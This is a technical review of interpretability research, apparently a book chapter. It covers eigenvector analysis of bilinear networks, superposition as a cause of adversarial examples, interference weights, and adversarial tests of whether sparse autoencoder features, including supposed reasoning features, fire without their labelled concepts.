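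The results count against the functional label "detects the digit 3". The eigenvector for 3 resembles a 3, but the mask built from it does not, and the mask still pushes the network towards answering 3. Refuting the label requires a masked image that the network calls a 3 and a person does not. Pearce and colleagues show examples but report no human ratings. The edge attack is more convincing, because nobody could draw a 3 using only the outer pixels. However, it targeted an unregularized network, so it does not refute the label for the one trained with noise.

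Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples can exploit patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. Pearce and colleagues see the masks as a toy example of this.

A mask can have negative values, and adding them to black pixels gives values below zero, which no image contains. Setting those values to zero would produce a real image, but the mask would no longer cancel the other patterns exactly. A claim about real images therefore needs a test on inputs adjusted in this way.

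### A network whose rule is known

Nobody knows for certain the right description of an ordinary digit classifier's mechanism, so Pearce and colleagues also tried their method on a task with a known answer. The task came from a challenge that Stephen Casper set for interpretability researchers in 2023, which was to work out the rule a network had learned for labelling MNIST images "true" or "false". The rule was that an image is "true" if it closely resembles either a particular image of a 1 or the same image with light and dark swapped.

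Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the original challenge in 2023 with a combination of methods, using the dataset and a hint. The eigenvector method doesn't work on Casper's original network, which isn't bilinear. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same rule and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores.

One eigenvalue stood out at 0.19, while the next largest in size were −0.04, 0.02 and −0.02. The main pattern has positive regions that match the target image and negative regions that match its negative. Squaring the overlap makes the score high in both cases, which is the rule Casper chose. This pattern alone was enough to do the task. The patterns with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit accidents of the training images, and they disappeared with stronger regularization.

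This network did need biases, because it has to compare the similarity with a threshold. Without them, training produced solutions that didn't generalize well. Biases fit into the same algebra if we add one more input that always equals 1.

The check shows that the method can recover a known rule from weights, but the case was favourable because "similar to the target or to its opposite" is almost exactly what a single squared overlap computes. A rule such as "the digit contains a closed loop" would have no such simple form, and the network might spread it over many patterns. Pearce and colleagues also knew the rule when they looked at the pictures. A harder test would ask people who had not seen the rule to state it from the weights, then search for images on which their rule and the network give different answers.

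The small eigenvalues suggest that such images are close to the threshold. At a given input length, the pattern with eigenvalue −0.04 can lower the score by about a fifth as much as the main pattern can raise it. This could reverse the answer for an image that only just qualifies as "true", but it will rarely matter for one far from the threshold.

### When the search has an exact answer

For a single bilinear layer, we can sometimes find the worst possible counterexample without searching at all. Suppose $Q$ has eigenvalues 5, 2 and −0.3, and a researcher keeps the first two terms:

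$$h(x) = 5\,(v_1 \cdot x)^2 + 2\,(v_2 \cdot x)^2$$

The error is then exactly the term left out, $0.3\,(v_3 \cdot x)^2$. Among inputs of length at most $R$, the overlap with $v_3$ is largest when the input points along $v_3$, and it then equals $R$. The worst error is therefore

$$\max_{\lVert x\rVert \le R}\,|s(x) - h(x)| = 0.3\,R^2$$

and the inputs that reach it are $R v_3$ and $-R v_3$. On these inputs, the shortened formula predicts a score of 0, while the network returns $-0.3R^2$.

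With a tolerance of 1.2, the claim is true for every input of length up to 2 and false for some input at every greater length. A gradient search could have found the same counterexample but could not have shown that no worse input exists.

The worst error from dropping terms is the largest dropped eigenvalue, ignoring its sign, times $R^2$, however many terms are dropped. The patterns are at right angles, so an input's squared overlaps with them add up to at most $R^2$, and it cannot overlap fully with all of them at once. If a researcher drops 500 terms whose eigenvalues are all at most 0.05 in size, the error is therefore at most $0.05R^2$, rather than the $25R^2$ found by adding up the worst error for each term.

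The same calculation works for a comparison between two outputs. Subtracting the interaction matrix for 8 from the one for 3 gives the matrix for the difference between their scores. This difference is often better to study than a single score, since a classifier's answer depends on which score is highest.

The difficulty of the calculation depends on the domain. If the domain is every input within some distance of a particular photograph, the error is still quadratic, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. Finding the exact maximum is hard in general if each pixel must lie between 0 and 1, because $R v_3$ may not be a possible image. The eigenvalue still gives an upper limit on the error. An image of 784 pixels has a squared length of at most 784, so the error in this example can't exceed $0.3 \times 784$, or about 235. The largest error on real images may be far smaller.

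Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's output by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out. The example above is the simplest version of this, and it is a stricter test than checking accuracy on test images because the largest eigenvalue left out limits the error on every input of a given length.

### Language models and deeper networks

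Nearly all of this depends on having one bilinear layer and knowing which output to study. Digit classifiers meet both conditions. In a language model, the outputs of a middle layer have no obvious meanings, so Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders they trained on the model's activations. Their analysis of the weights therefore starts from directions derived from data.

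Pearce and colleagues' main example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words more likely next, as in "not bad, good". Its interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. They are close to the equal and opposite pair that a multiplication produces, which fits the mechanism they describe, in which the feature responds when a negation and a negative sentiment occur together.

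The fit to the model's behaviour is looser than in the digit networks. On inputs where the feature is active, the two-pattern approximation correlates at 0.76 with the feature's true activation, which leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained. Across the features of three language models, single-pattern approximations had an average correlation of about 0.65, and two-pattern approximations exceeded 0.75 for most features.

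These averages also cover only inputs on which the feature is active, so they can't rule out false alarms, where the approximation predicts a strong response but the feature is inactive. Correlations on inactive inputs were generally lower, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to noise. An adversarial search would be a good way to check for false alarms, but they tested their attacks only on images.

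The choice of sparse autoencoder makes a large difference too. When Pearce and colleagues trained one for 16 times as many steps, the average correlation with two patterns rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed. Whether a mechanism looks simple can therefore depend on the training time of the autoencoder used to find its outputs.

One partial remedy is to find the output directions from the weights as well. A higher-order version of the singular value decomposition finds the outputs and inputs that interact most strongly. On MNIST, its top direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a horizontal one, particularly 5. Less important directions were harder to describe.

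Depth is a bigger problem because, with two bilinear layers, each score is a fourth-degree formula in the inputs, and the eigenvalues of a single table no longer give its worst case. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues worked backwards through a two-layer digit network. They found the patterns in the last layer that affect a digit's score, then treated each pattern as an output of the previous layer and decomposed it again. For a network 300 units wide, this gives up to 90,000 patterns per digit, and a third layer would raise that to 27 million. They concluded that the approach is unlikely to be useful by itself for very large models or those with attention.

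*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes deep networks made from bilinear parts more compactly. Writing the whole network as one table of coefficients can be impractical, but that table splits into smaller ones, each belonging to a layer, which makes the formulas of deep networks easier to store and compare. The same approach covers transformers with bilinear layers and bilinear attention, which reportedly perform about as well as standard ones. Finding the input that breaks a shortened version of such a formula is a separate problem, and there is no reason to expect an answer as simple as a single eigenvector.

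In a deep model, even an exact worst-case vector for one layer may not give an actual counterexample, because there may be no text that makes the earlier layers produce it. To refute a claim about text, a researcher still has to search for text that produces a vector close to the worst case.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) applies bilinear algebra to the autoencoders themselves. Each feature's activation is a product of two weighted sums, $(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$, so its interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. From the weights, one can therefore calculate that the largest activation for any input of length $R$ is

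$$\frac{R^2}{2}\left(\lVert l\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert + l \cdot r\right)$$

For features of this kind, feature visualization over a ball of inputs needs no optimization program.

Most language models in use are not bilinear. Their gated layers multiply two weighted sums, but first pass one of them through a nonlinear function. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that such layers have no table like the bilinear one, and argues that researchers would have to train a bilinear model from scratch.

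Pearce and colleagues used less compute by starting with TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removing the nonlinear rule during 400 million tokens of further training. The model ended with a loss of 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that received the same training and kept the rule. The difference is fairly small, but the bilinear version is still a different network, so an attack that succeeds on it would have to be tried on the original before it could refute a claim about the original.

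It isn't clear how much performance a fully readable model would give up. In Pearce and colleagues' small language models, bilinear layers matched the usual gated ones for the same training time but needed about 6% more data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers lag behind in some settings, and proposes a modified activation function intended to close the gap while keeping the patterns in the weights readable. But if a layer isn't exactly quadratic, the eigenvalue calculation can bound its error only with a separate limit on how far the layer departs from the quadratic formula.

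## Why can a claim that fits the data fail on optimized inputs?

A researcher reading a mechanism from the weights keeps a few large terms and drops thousands of small ones that hardly affect the test results. But the small terms may have little effect only because they usually cancel, and an optimized input could make them add up instead. The terms dropped from a bilinear layer's formula can't all reach their maximum together, because their eigenvectors are at right angles, but most readings of weights have no such limit.

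### How small terms add up

Suppose a unit's output contains one large term, which the claim describes, and 10,000 small ones, which it leaves out. Each small term is an input number, either +1 or −1, times a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs of these terms are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total averages zero, with a typical size of

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$$

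An attacker who knows the weights can choose each input number to match the sign of its weight. Every term is then positive, and the total is

$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$$

Suppose the claim allows an error of up to 5. Fewer than one in a million random inputs exceed that, so even a large test set would probably contain no counterexample. But if an input has 5,000 positive terms and 5,000 negative ones, reversing 300 of the negative terms produces an error of 6. The gradient shows which terms to reverse, because the slope for each input number is its weight.

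The ratio of the worst total to the typical one grows with the square root of the number of terms, so it is 10 for 100 terms and 100 for 10,000. Limiting the input's length doesn't rule out the worst total, because the aligned input is exactly as long as the random ones.

In real data, the signs are not independent. But if the small terms often lined up on those inputs, testing would show large errors. Good test results therefore show that alignment is rare in the data, though it could still be easy to produce on purpose.

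### Superposition and interference

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives one reason why networks contain so many small terms. A layer with 20 dimensions can hold only 20 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Each active feature then slightly affects the readings of others. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive.

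Their toy model compresses a list of feature values $x$ and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $b$ is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W^\top W$ holds the overlap between every pair of feature directions, so row $i$ shows how much each feature affects the reading of feature $i$.

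When Elhage and colleagues gave the model two dimensions for five features, each absent 90% of the time, it arranged them as a pentagon. If the directions have length 1, the first feature's row is

$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$$

A neighboring feature with a value of 1 adds 0.31 to the first feature's reading, which a bias of −0.31 would cancel. If both neighbors are active and the other features are not, they add 0.62, so even with the bias, the reconstruction gives the first feature a value of 0.31 although it is absent. If features are active independently, both neighbors are active on only 1% of inputs, but an attacker can activate both on every input.

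To measure vulnerability, Elhage and colleagues allowed input changes of up to 10% of the average input length. Gradient search worked badly on very sparse inputs because the ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time, leaving no gradient to follow. They therefore built attacks from the weights, changing the input along each row of $W^\top W$ and keeping the most damaging result. Measured this way, vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

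We can estimate how much superposition helps an attacker. If 100 features of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, each row of $W^\top W$ has a squared length of 100/20 = 5. Before the bias and ReLU, a change along that row moves the feature's reading $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as far as a change of the same size could without superposition. This is much less than the hundredfold gap above because it compares attacks with and without superposition, while the earlier figure compared an attack with random inputs.

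More training data may not remove the weakness. Elhage and colleagues point out that even with unlimited sparse data, the solution that performs best on average uses superposition. But they were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Attacks predicted from feature geometry

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, followed this up with 30 toy models, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They varied sparsity to change the amount of superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With attacks built from the weights, the correlation between the two was about 0.99. Training models on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference in an ordinary model was about twice that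 in a robust one.

Gorton and Lewis attribute the failures to the learned biases, which are large enough to suppress the leaks on ordinary inputs but not a coordinated leak from many features. Varying sparsity also changes the data on which they measured vulnerability, although they expected this to make them underestimate the effect.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a task where a program can recompute the right answer after any change to the input. The input lists evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class.

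Our own small example has four classes in two dimensions, with 1 opposite 3 and 2 opposite 4. The score for class 1 is $x_1 - x_3$, and the score for class 2 is $x_2 - x_4$. The input (0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) gives scores of 0.7 and 0.6, so the network correctly chooses class 1. Changing each number by 0.03 gives (0.77, 0.73, 0.13, 0.07). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the scores are now 0.64 and 0.66, so the network chooses class 2. Half of the change in the score difference came from classes 3 and 4, which should not have affected the choice.

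For a network of this kind, Stevinson and colleagues prove that the most effective change of a given length for moving the answer from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Here $W_e$ holds the compression weights, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. They compared this prediction with attacks found by projected gradient descent. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, versus about zero for random directions. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of a score difference in a linear network, and a gradient attack should roughly follow it whether or not the features overlap.

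Their other experiments test superposition more directly. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not affect its inputs.

When the inputs were independent, only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another trained from a different random start, because each network arranged its features differently. When neighboring classes tended to be active together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks worked on the other network.

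For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. From the output weights, they predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, making the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten.

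The 0.89 comes from a poor classifier, with 59% accuracy compared with 89% at ten dimensions. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is a better test because accuracy changed much less, from 66% with 20 dimensions to 70% with 100. The correlation there fell from 0.61 to 0.34. Overlap between output classes therefore predicts much more about attacks when the classifier has few dimensions for its classes than when it has many. Stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can have the same effect as a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

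Evidence from inside larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18, an image classifier. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. This increase is consistent with the attack working through many interfering features, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also need more features to describe any unfamiliar activation.

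### Interference in a language model's weights

Superposition affects weights as well as activations. If two layers each store overlapping features, the calculated connections between those features include some that exist only because of the overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. The note describes them as essentially noise that makes the model's predictions worse, or at least no better. In one of its toy models, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

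Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a trained one-layer transformer. They expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection rarely matters, because other paths through the model outweigh it. But a researcher who kept only the largest weights would keep this one and might invent a purpose for it.

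Turner and colleagues got better results by ranking connections by their average effect on the model's output, measured over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% with the smallest effect, about 230 million connections, raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. The reduced model is therefore a very good description of average behavior on ordinary text.

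Turner and colleagues did not run attacks, so nobody has shown whether the claim would hold if someone searched for text on which the removed connections line up. Text makes this alignment harder because each position holds exactly one token, so an attacker can't slightly activate thousands of tokens at once. The attacker would have to combine effects through the model's features and through attention to earlier tokens. We therefore can't assume that the hundredfold figure applies to this model.

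### When the dropped terms do useful work

Dropped terms sometimes carry signal. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found that simplified models can fail on unfamiliar inputs that nobody had optimized. They trained small transformers on strings of matched brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that an attention head compares to select earlier tokens, keeping only the directions along which those vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings.

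With four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A version with eight dimensions also did poorly at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Someone relying on either simplified model would have underestimated what the network could do.

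Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on its top-scoring token, a change that requires no data. The simplified model matched the original on new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so it would have led a researcher to overestimate the original's accuracy there.

They found similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the original model less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but more deeply nested Java didn't lower agreement. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head lowered agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

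Friedman and colleagues suggest that their simplified bracket models kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that mattered on new inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this kind of loss. A network restricted to its two directions of greatest variation still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions.

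These experiments simplified activations rather than weights, but dropping weights because they matter little on familiar data carries the same risk. More varied test data may be enough to show that useful computation is missing, but leaks that cancel on nearly all inputs are much harder to find without searching for inputs where they don't cancel.

### Predictive patterns as a rival explanation

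Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to predictive but fragile patterns in the data. Using these patterns makes a network more accurate but also easier to fool. A label such as "detects ears" could therefore fail even if the researcher kept all the small terms, because one of the large terms might respond to a pattern that usually accompanies ears.

In their best-known experiment, they altered images to make a network give wrong answers, labeled the images with those answers, and trained a second network on them. The second network classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack could activate interfering combinations of useful circuits, which would also carry such information. This explanation requires the two networks to have similar interference, which is possible given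 the 98% transfer rate in the toy experiments. The result therefore fits both explanations.

Changing the number of dimensions while keeping the data fixed would help to separate the two explanations. If interference is responsible, adding dimensions should make the network harder to fool, whereas predictive patterns in the data would remain exploitable. The toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues behaved as the interference explanation predicts, but their task contained no fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe. The result shows that superposition can cause vulnerability, which is all Stevinson and colleagues claim. Their image classifiers could still be fooled with ten dimensions for ten classes, although earlier layers may have contained superposition.

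Another good test would be to repeat the mislabeled-image experiment with a second network whose features are arranged very differently. This network should still learn the classes from predictive patterns, but not from interference specific to the first network.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on attacked inputs reduces superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of features in use from how evenly an autoencoder's activity is spread among its features. By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while making the network more robust. This happened when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, while harder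 tasks or smaller networks led to fewer features.

This counts against the view that more superposition always means more vulnerability. Interference could still be a cause, because the same number of features can overlap in more or less harmful ways. Gorton and Lewis found that toy models with equal superposition differed in robustness. But anyone who explains vulnerability by how the features are arranged should say in advance which arrangements are vulnerable, or the explanation will fit any result.

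In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to join the two explanations by proposing that adversarial training removes fragile features and so leaves the network fewer to store. In a toy model with 100 features, he multiplied 30 of them by 6 to make them "robust" and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them "non-robust". Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, including two at which ordinary training removed none.

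The result depends heavily on that choice of sizes. The attacks were 10% of the average input length, which by a rough calculation is more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take. The model also lost little by dropping features that small. The experiment shows that adversarial training can discard weak features, but not that the fragile patterns in photographs are weak in this sense.

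A more direct test of a particular mechanism claim is to compare the observed error with the error that the dropped terms predict, as in the worked example. If the dropped terms sum to almost zero and a functional label still fails, the failure comes from the large terms, which may be responding to a predictive pattern that the label doesn't mention.

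## Can an interpretable feature be made to fire without its concept?

Researchers often describe a language model as a set of features with short labels, such as "French text" or "legal language", and rarely describe it weight by weight. Each label is a mechanism claim about which texts make a feature fire. One can test the claim by searching for a text that makes the feature fire even though the concept is absent.

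### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each position in a text, a layer of a language model produces a list of activations, $h$. Single entries of $h$ are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites $h$ as a much longer list of features, $z$, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

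The function $\phi$ sets most features to zero. Each feature has a row in the encoder table $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it fires, and a column in the decoder table $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activations. One autoencoder that Ladner and Althoff studied rewrites the 768 activations of a GPT-2 layer as 24,576 features. Training uses activations from ordinary text, but no information about concepts, to adjust the weights so that $\hat h$ stays close to $h$ while few features are active.

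A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates a step of the model's computation instead of only redescribing the activations at one point.

In both cases, the features are learned from activations. They don't come from the language model's own weights, as the digit patterns in a bilinear layer do. However, the encoder weights do fix exactly when a feature fires. If $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero, feature $i$ fires when

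$$e_i \cdot h + b_i > 0$$

where $e_i$ is the feature's row of encoder weights. For example, a feature with weights (2, −1) and constant −1 fires on the activations (1.5, 0.5), where the sum is 1.5, but not on (0.5, 1), where it is −1. Other designs are stricter. JumpReLU autoencoders require the sum to exceed a learned threshold, and TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ features with the highest sums.

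This condition is exact for all activations, but the label is a claim about text. The feature in the example fires on every activation on one side of a line, including activations that no ordinary text produces, so text about the right concept is only one way to make it fire.

### How features get their labels

Researchers usually label a feature by summarizing the inputs that activate it. A program runs the model on a large collection of texts and records the passages where the feature is most active. A second language model then reads those passages and writes a short description. Neuronpedia, a public website, publishes many of these descriptions.

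Labeling a feature from its strongest examples can mislead in two ways. Those examples are a poor guide to weaker activations, which may come from quite different texts. The labeler also never sees texts that contain the concept but don't activate the feature. If a feature labeled "French text" doesn't activate on French poetry, its top examples won't show this.

Researchers first found false alarms of this kind in image classifiers. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used evolutionary search and gradients to produce images that people see as static or abstract patterns. A classifier assigned such images to familiar classes, like "king penguin", with over 99% confidence. These images refute the claim that a high penguin score means the picture contains a penguin.

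In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They found high error rates, counting both false alarms and misses, even for the descriptions with the best scores.

### Moving a feature by changing one word

Li and colleagues asked how far an attacker can change a sparse autoencoder's features by changing a single token. They varied three things, which gave eight kinds of attack:

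- The attack could be targeted, making the features resemble those of a second, unrelated text, or untargeted, simply moving them away from the original.
- It could aim at all of the most active features together or at one chosen feature.
- It could replace a token or add one at the end.

These attacks targeted five sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with about 16,000 to 131,000 features each. The texts came from four datasets, which included business and sports headlines, positive and negative film reviews, and sentences about art and science. Each text was followed by the words "The previous sentence is about", and the features were read at the end of this phrase, where the model's activations should represent what the sentence meant.

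In the main results, a targeted attack on the largest Gemma autoencoder nearly doubled the overlap between a text's top features and those of an unrelated text. Attacks on single features succeeded for over 60% of the chosen features, or about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. These rates are averages over attacks at every position in the text, including positions where no replacement may work, so an attacker who could choose the position would do at least as well.

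The attacks consistently failed only when they tried to switch on the features with the lowest scores on a text. Li and colleagues think many of these are dead features, which no input activates. They conclude that a feature can probably be manipulated if it is neither always on nor always off.

In one example, the target headline was "Owners Seek Best Ballpark Deal for Expos", where the chosen feature ranked third. The same feature ranked 9,715th in the original headline, "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut". Replacing "bounce" with "estate" moved it up to ninth.

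This is a large change for one word, but Li and colleagues give no label for the feature, so we can't tell whether it fired without its concept. A ballpark deal and the word "estate" both relate to property. If the feature represents property, the attack may have added that concept to the headline, and the feature's firing would be correct.

Their tests on features from Neuronpedia are easier to interpret. One feature is listed as active on words such as "was", "has" and "is". Its strongest example was a sentence about blood fats that ends "blood serum and liver was studied". Replacing the word "the" before "blood" with a fragment of computer code switched the feature off at the unchanged "was". If we read the label as a claim about all occurrences of those words, the feature should have stayed on.

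The experiments are strong evidence that an attacker can control individual features with very small edits. To show that a feature fires without its concept, a researcher also needs a stated label for the feature and a text that someone has judged not to fit that label.

### Features that seem to detect reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether "reasoning features" can be made to fire on text without reasoning. Earlier researchers had given that name to features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But written reasoning is also full of phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature that detects only those phrases would also be more active on it.

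For each model and layer, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the tokens that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into 64-token pieces of web text. In some versions they put three tokens at the start, and in others they scattered them, replaced random words or inserted short phrases. They measured the rise in activation in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$) and kept the largest rise for each feature.

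In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features responded. This counts rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations, where the activations with and without the inserted tokens overlap almost completely. If we count only large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range is 23% to 66%. In Gemma 2 2B, 1% or 2% of features showed an effect that large.

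Ma and colleagues also report the size of the activations for one layer of Gemma 3 12B:

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Web text with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning text | 558.3 | 144.2 |

The inserted tokens raised the mean almost to the level of reasoning text, but the median rose to less than half that level, so most of the rise in the mean seems to come from a minority of very strong responses. Even without the inserted tokens, the mean on plain web text was about three-quarters of the mean on reasoning text, which would cast doubt on a claim that these features fire only on reasoning.

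Features that didn't respond to inserted tokens got a harder test. The language model Gemini 3 Pro used each feature's top tokens and strongest examples to guess what the feature detects. It then wrote texts that fit the guess but contained no reasoning, to produce false alarms, and paraphrased the strongest reasoning examples, to produce misses. A text counted as a false alarm only if the feature's activation reached half of its highest value on the original reasoning samples, and as a miss only if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that value. The process stopped after three of each or after ten rounds.

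Ma and colleagues tested 248 features in this way, and Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features. It classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as detecting something else. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of phrases like "We are given".

A false alarm at half the maximum activation is a serious failure, and the program measured the activation directly. It is less certain that the text contains no reasoning, because the same language model wrote the texts and made the final judgment. A text written to sound like an explanation may well include some reasoning, so independent human judges would make the result more convincing.

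The result also needs a comparison group. Li and colleagues could use a single token to switch off about 90% of the features they chose, which suggests that few features of any kind would pass a determined search for counterexamples. If features with uncontroversial labels, such as "French text", also all failed Gemini's test, then zero out of 248 would be evidence about sparse autoencoders in general rather than about reasoning. If most of them passed, the case against the reasoning features would be much stronger.

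Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features that detect phrases. They assume that activations during reasoning combine a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction, with a part that varies with the content and is spread over many directions. A common form of sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty on every active feature, in proportion to its strength. In their simplified model, the optimal solution subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every entry and sets to zero any that would become negative.

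For example, suppose the cue has strength 1, the varying part is spread over 100 directions with a typical strength of 0.1 in each, and the penalty subtracts 0.3 from each strength. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7. The varying part survives in a given direction only if its strength there is more than three times the typical value, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The autoencoder therefore keeps the cue and loses nearly everything else, even though it has a suitable feature for every direction.

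This is a plausible account of how such features arise, but it assumes that the content of reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had a direction of strength 1, the penalty would preserve that direction just as it preserves the cue. Ma and colleagues use the model only to motivate their tests. They also say their results don't rule out features that combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

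### Stability under rewording

Ladner and Althoff studied whether features stay active when a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose one word in each sentence that has many dictionary senses, and reworded the text before it. The mildest change was to replace one word with a synonym. They compared the 20 most active features at the chosen word before and after the rewording, and measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

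The table gives the overlap under the mildest change at each model's worst layer:

| Model | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.56 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that about 8 or 9 of the 20 features remain, while 0.70 means that about 16 or 17 do. GPT-2's transcoder is much more stable than its sparse autoencoder, but in both Gemma models the sparse autoencoder is more stable, so neither design is more stable in general. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the overlap for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder fell to 0.05, or about 2 of the 20 features.

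These figures come from a gradient search over the region around the reworded sentences' activations, so the real sentences may keep more of their features. Ladner and Althoff also used a verification program to prove limits on the overlap throughout that region. Li and colleagues used real synonym swaps as a control. The swaps pushed some features out of a text's top set, but they didn't switch on or off any of the single features selected for testing, which were those with the highest or lowest activations on each text.

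*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this difference. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features, so a feature can disappear because another one overtakes it. Suppose that $k = 3$ and the four highest scores are 5, 3, 1.02 and 1.01. If a paraphrase lowers the third score to 1.00, that feature drops out, although the evidence for it has hardly changed.

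In a GPT-2 autoencoder, Huang and colleagues found that features closest to the cutoff dropped out under paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Raising $k$, the number of features allowed to be active, from 32 to 128 lowered the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase from 0.645 to 0.497, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the activations more accurately. The extra active features had weaker scores, which are packed more tightly around the cutoff.

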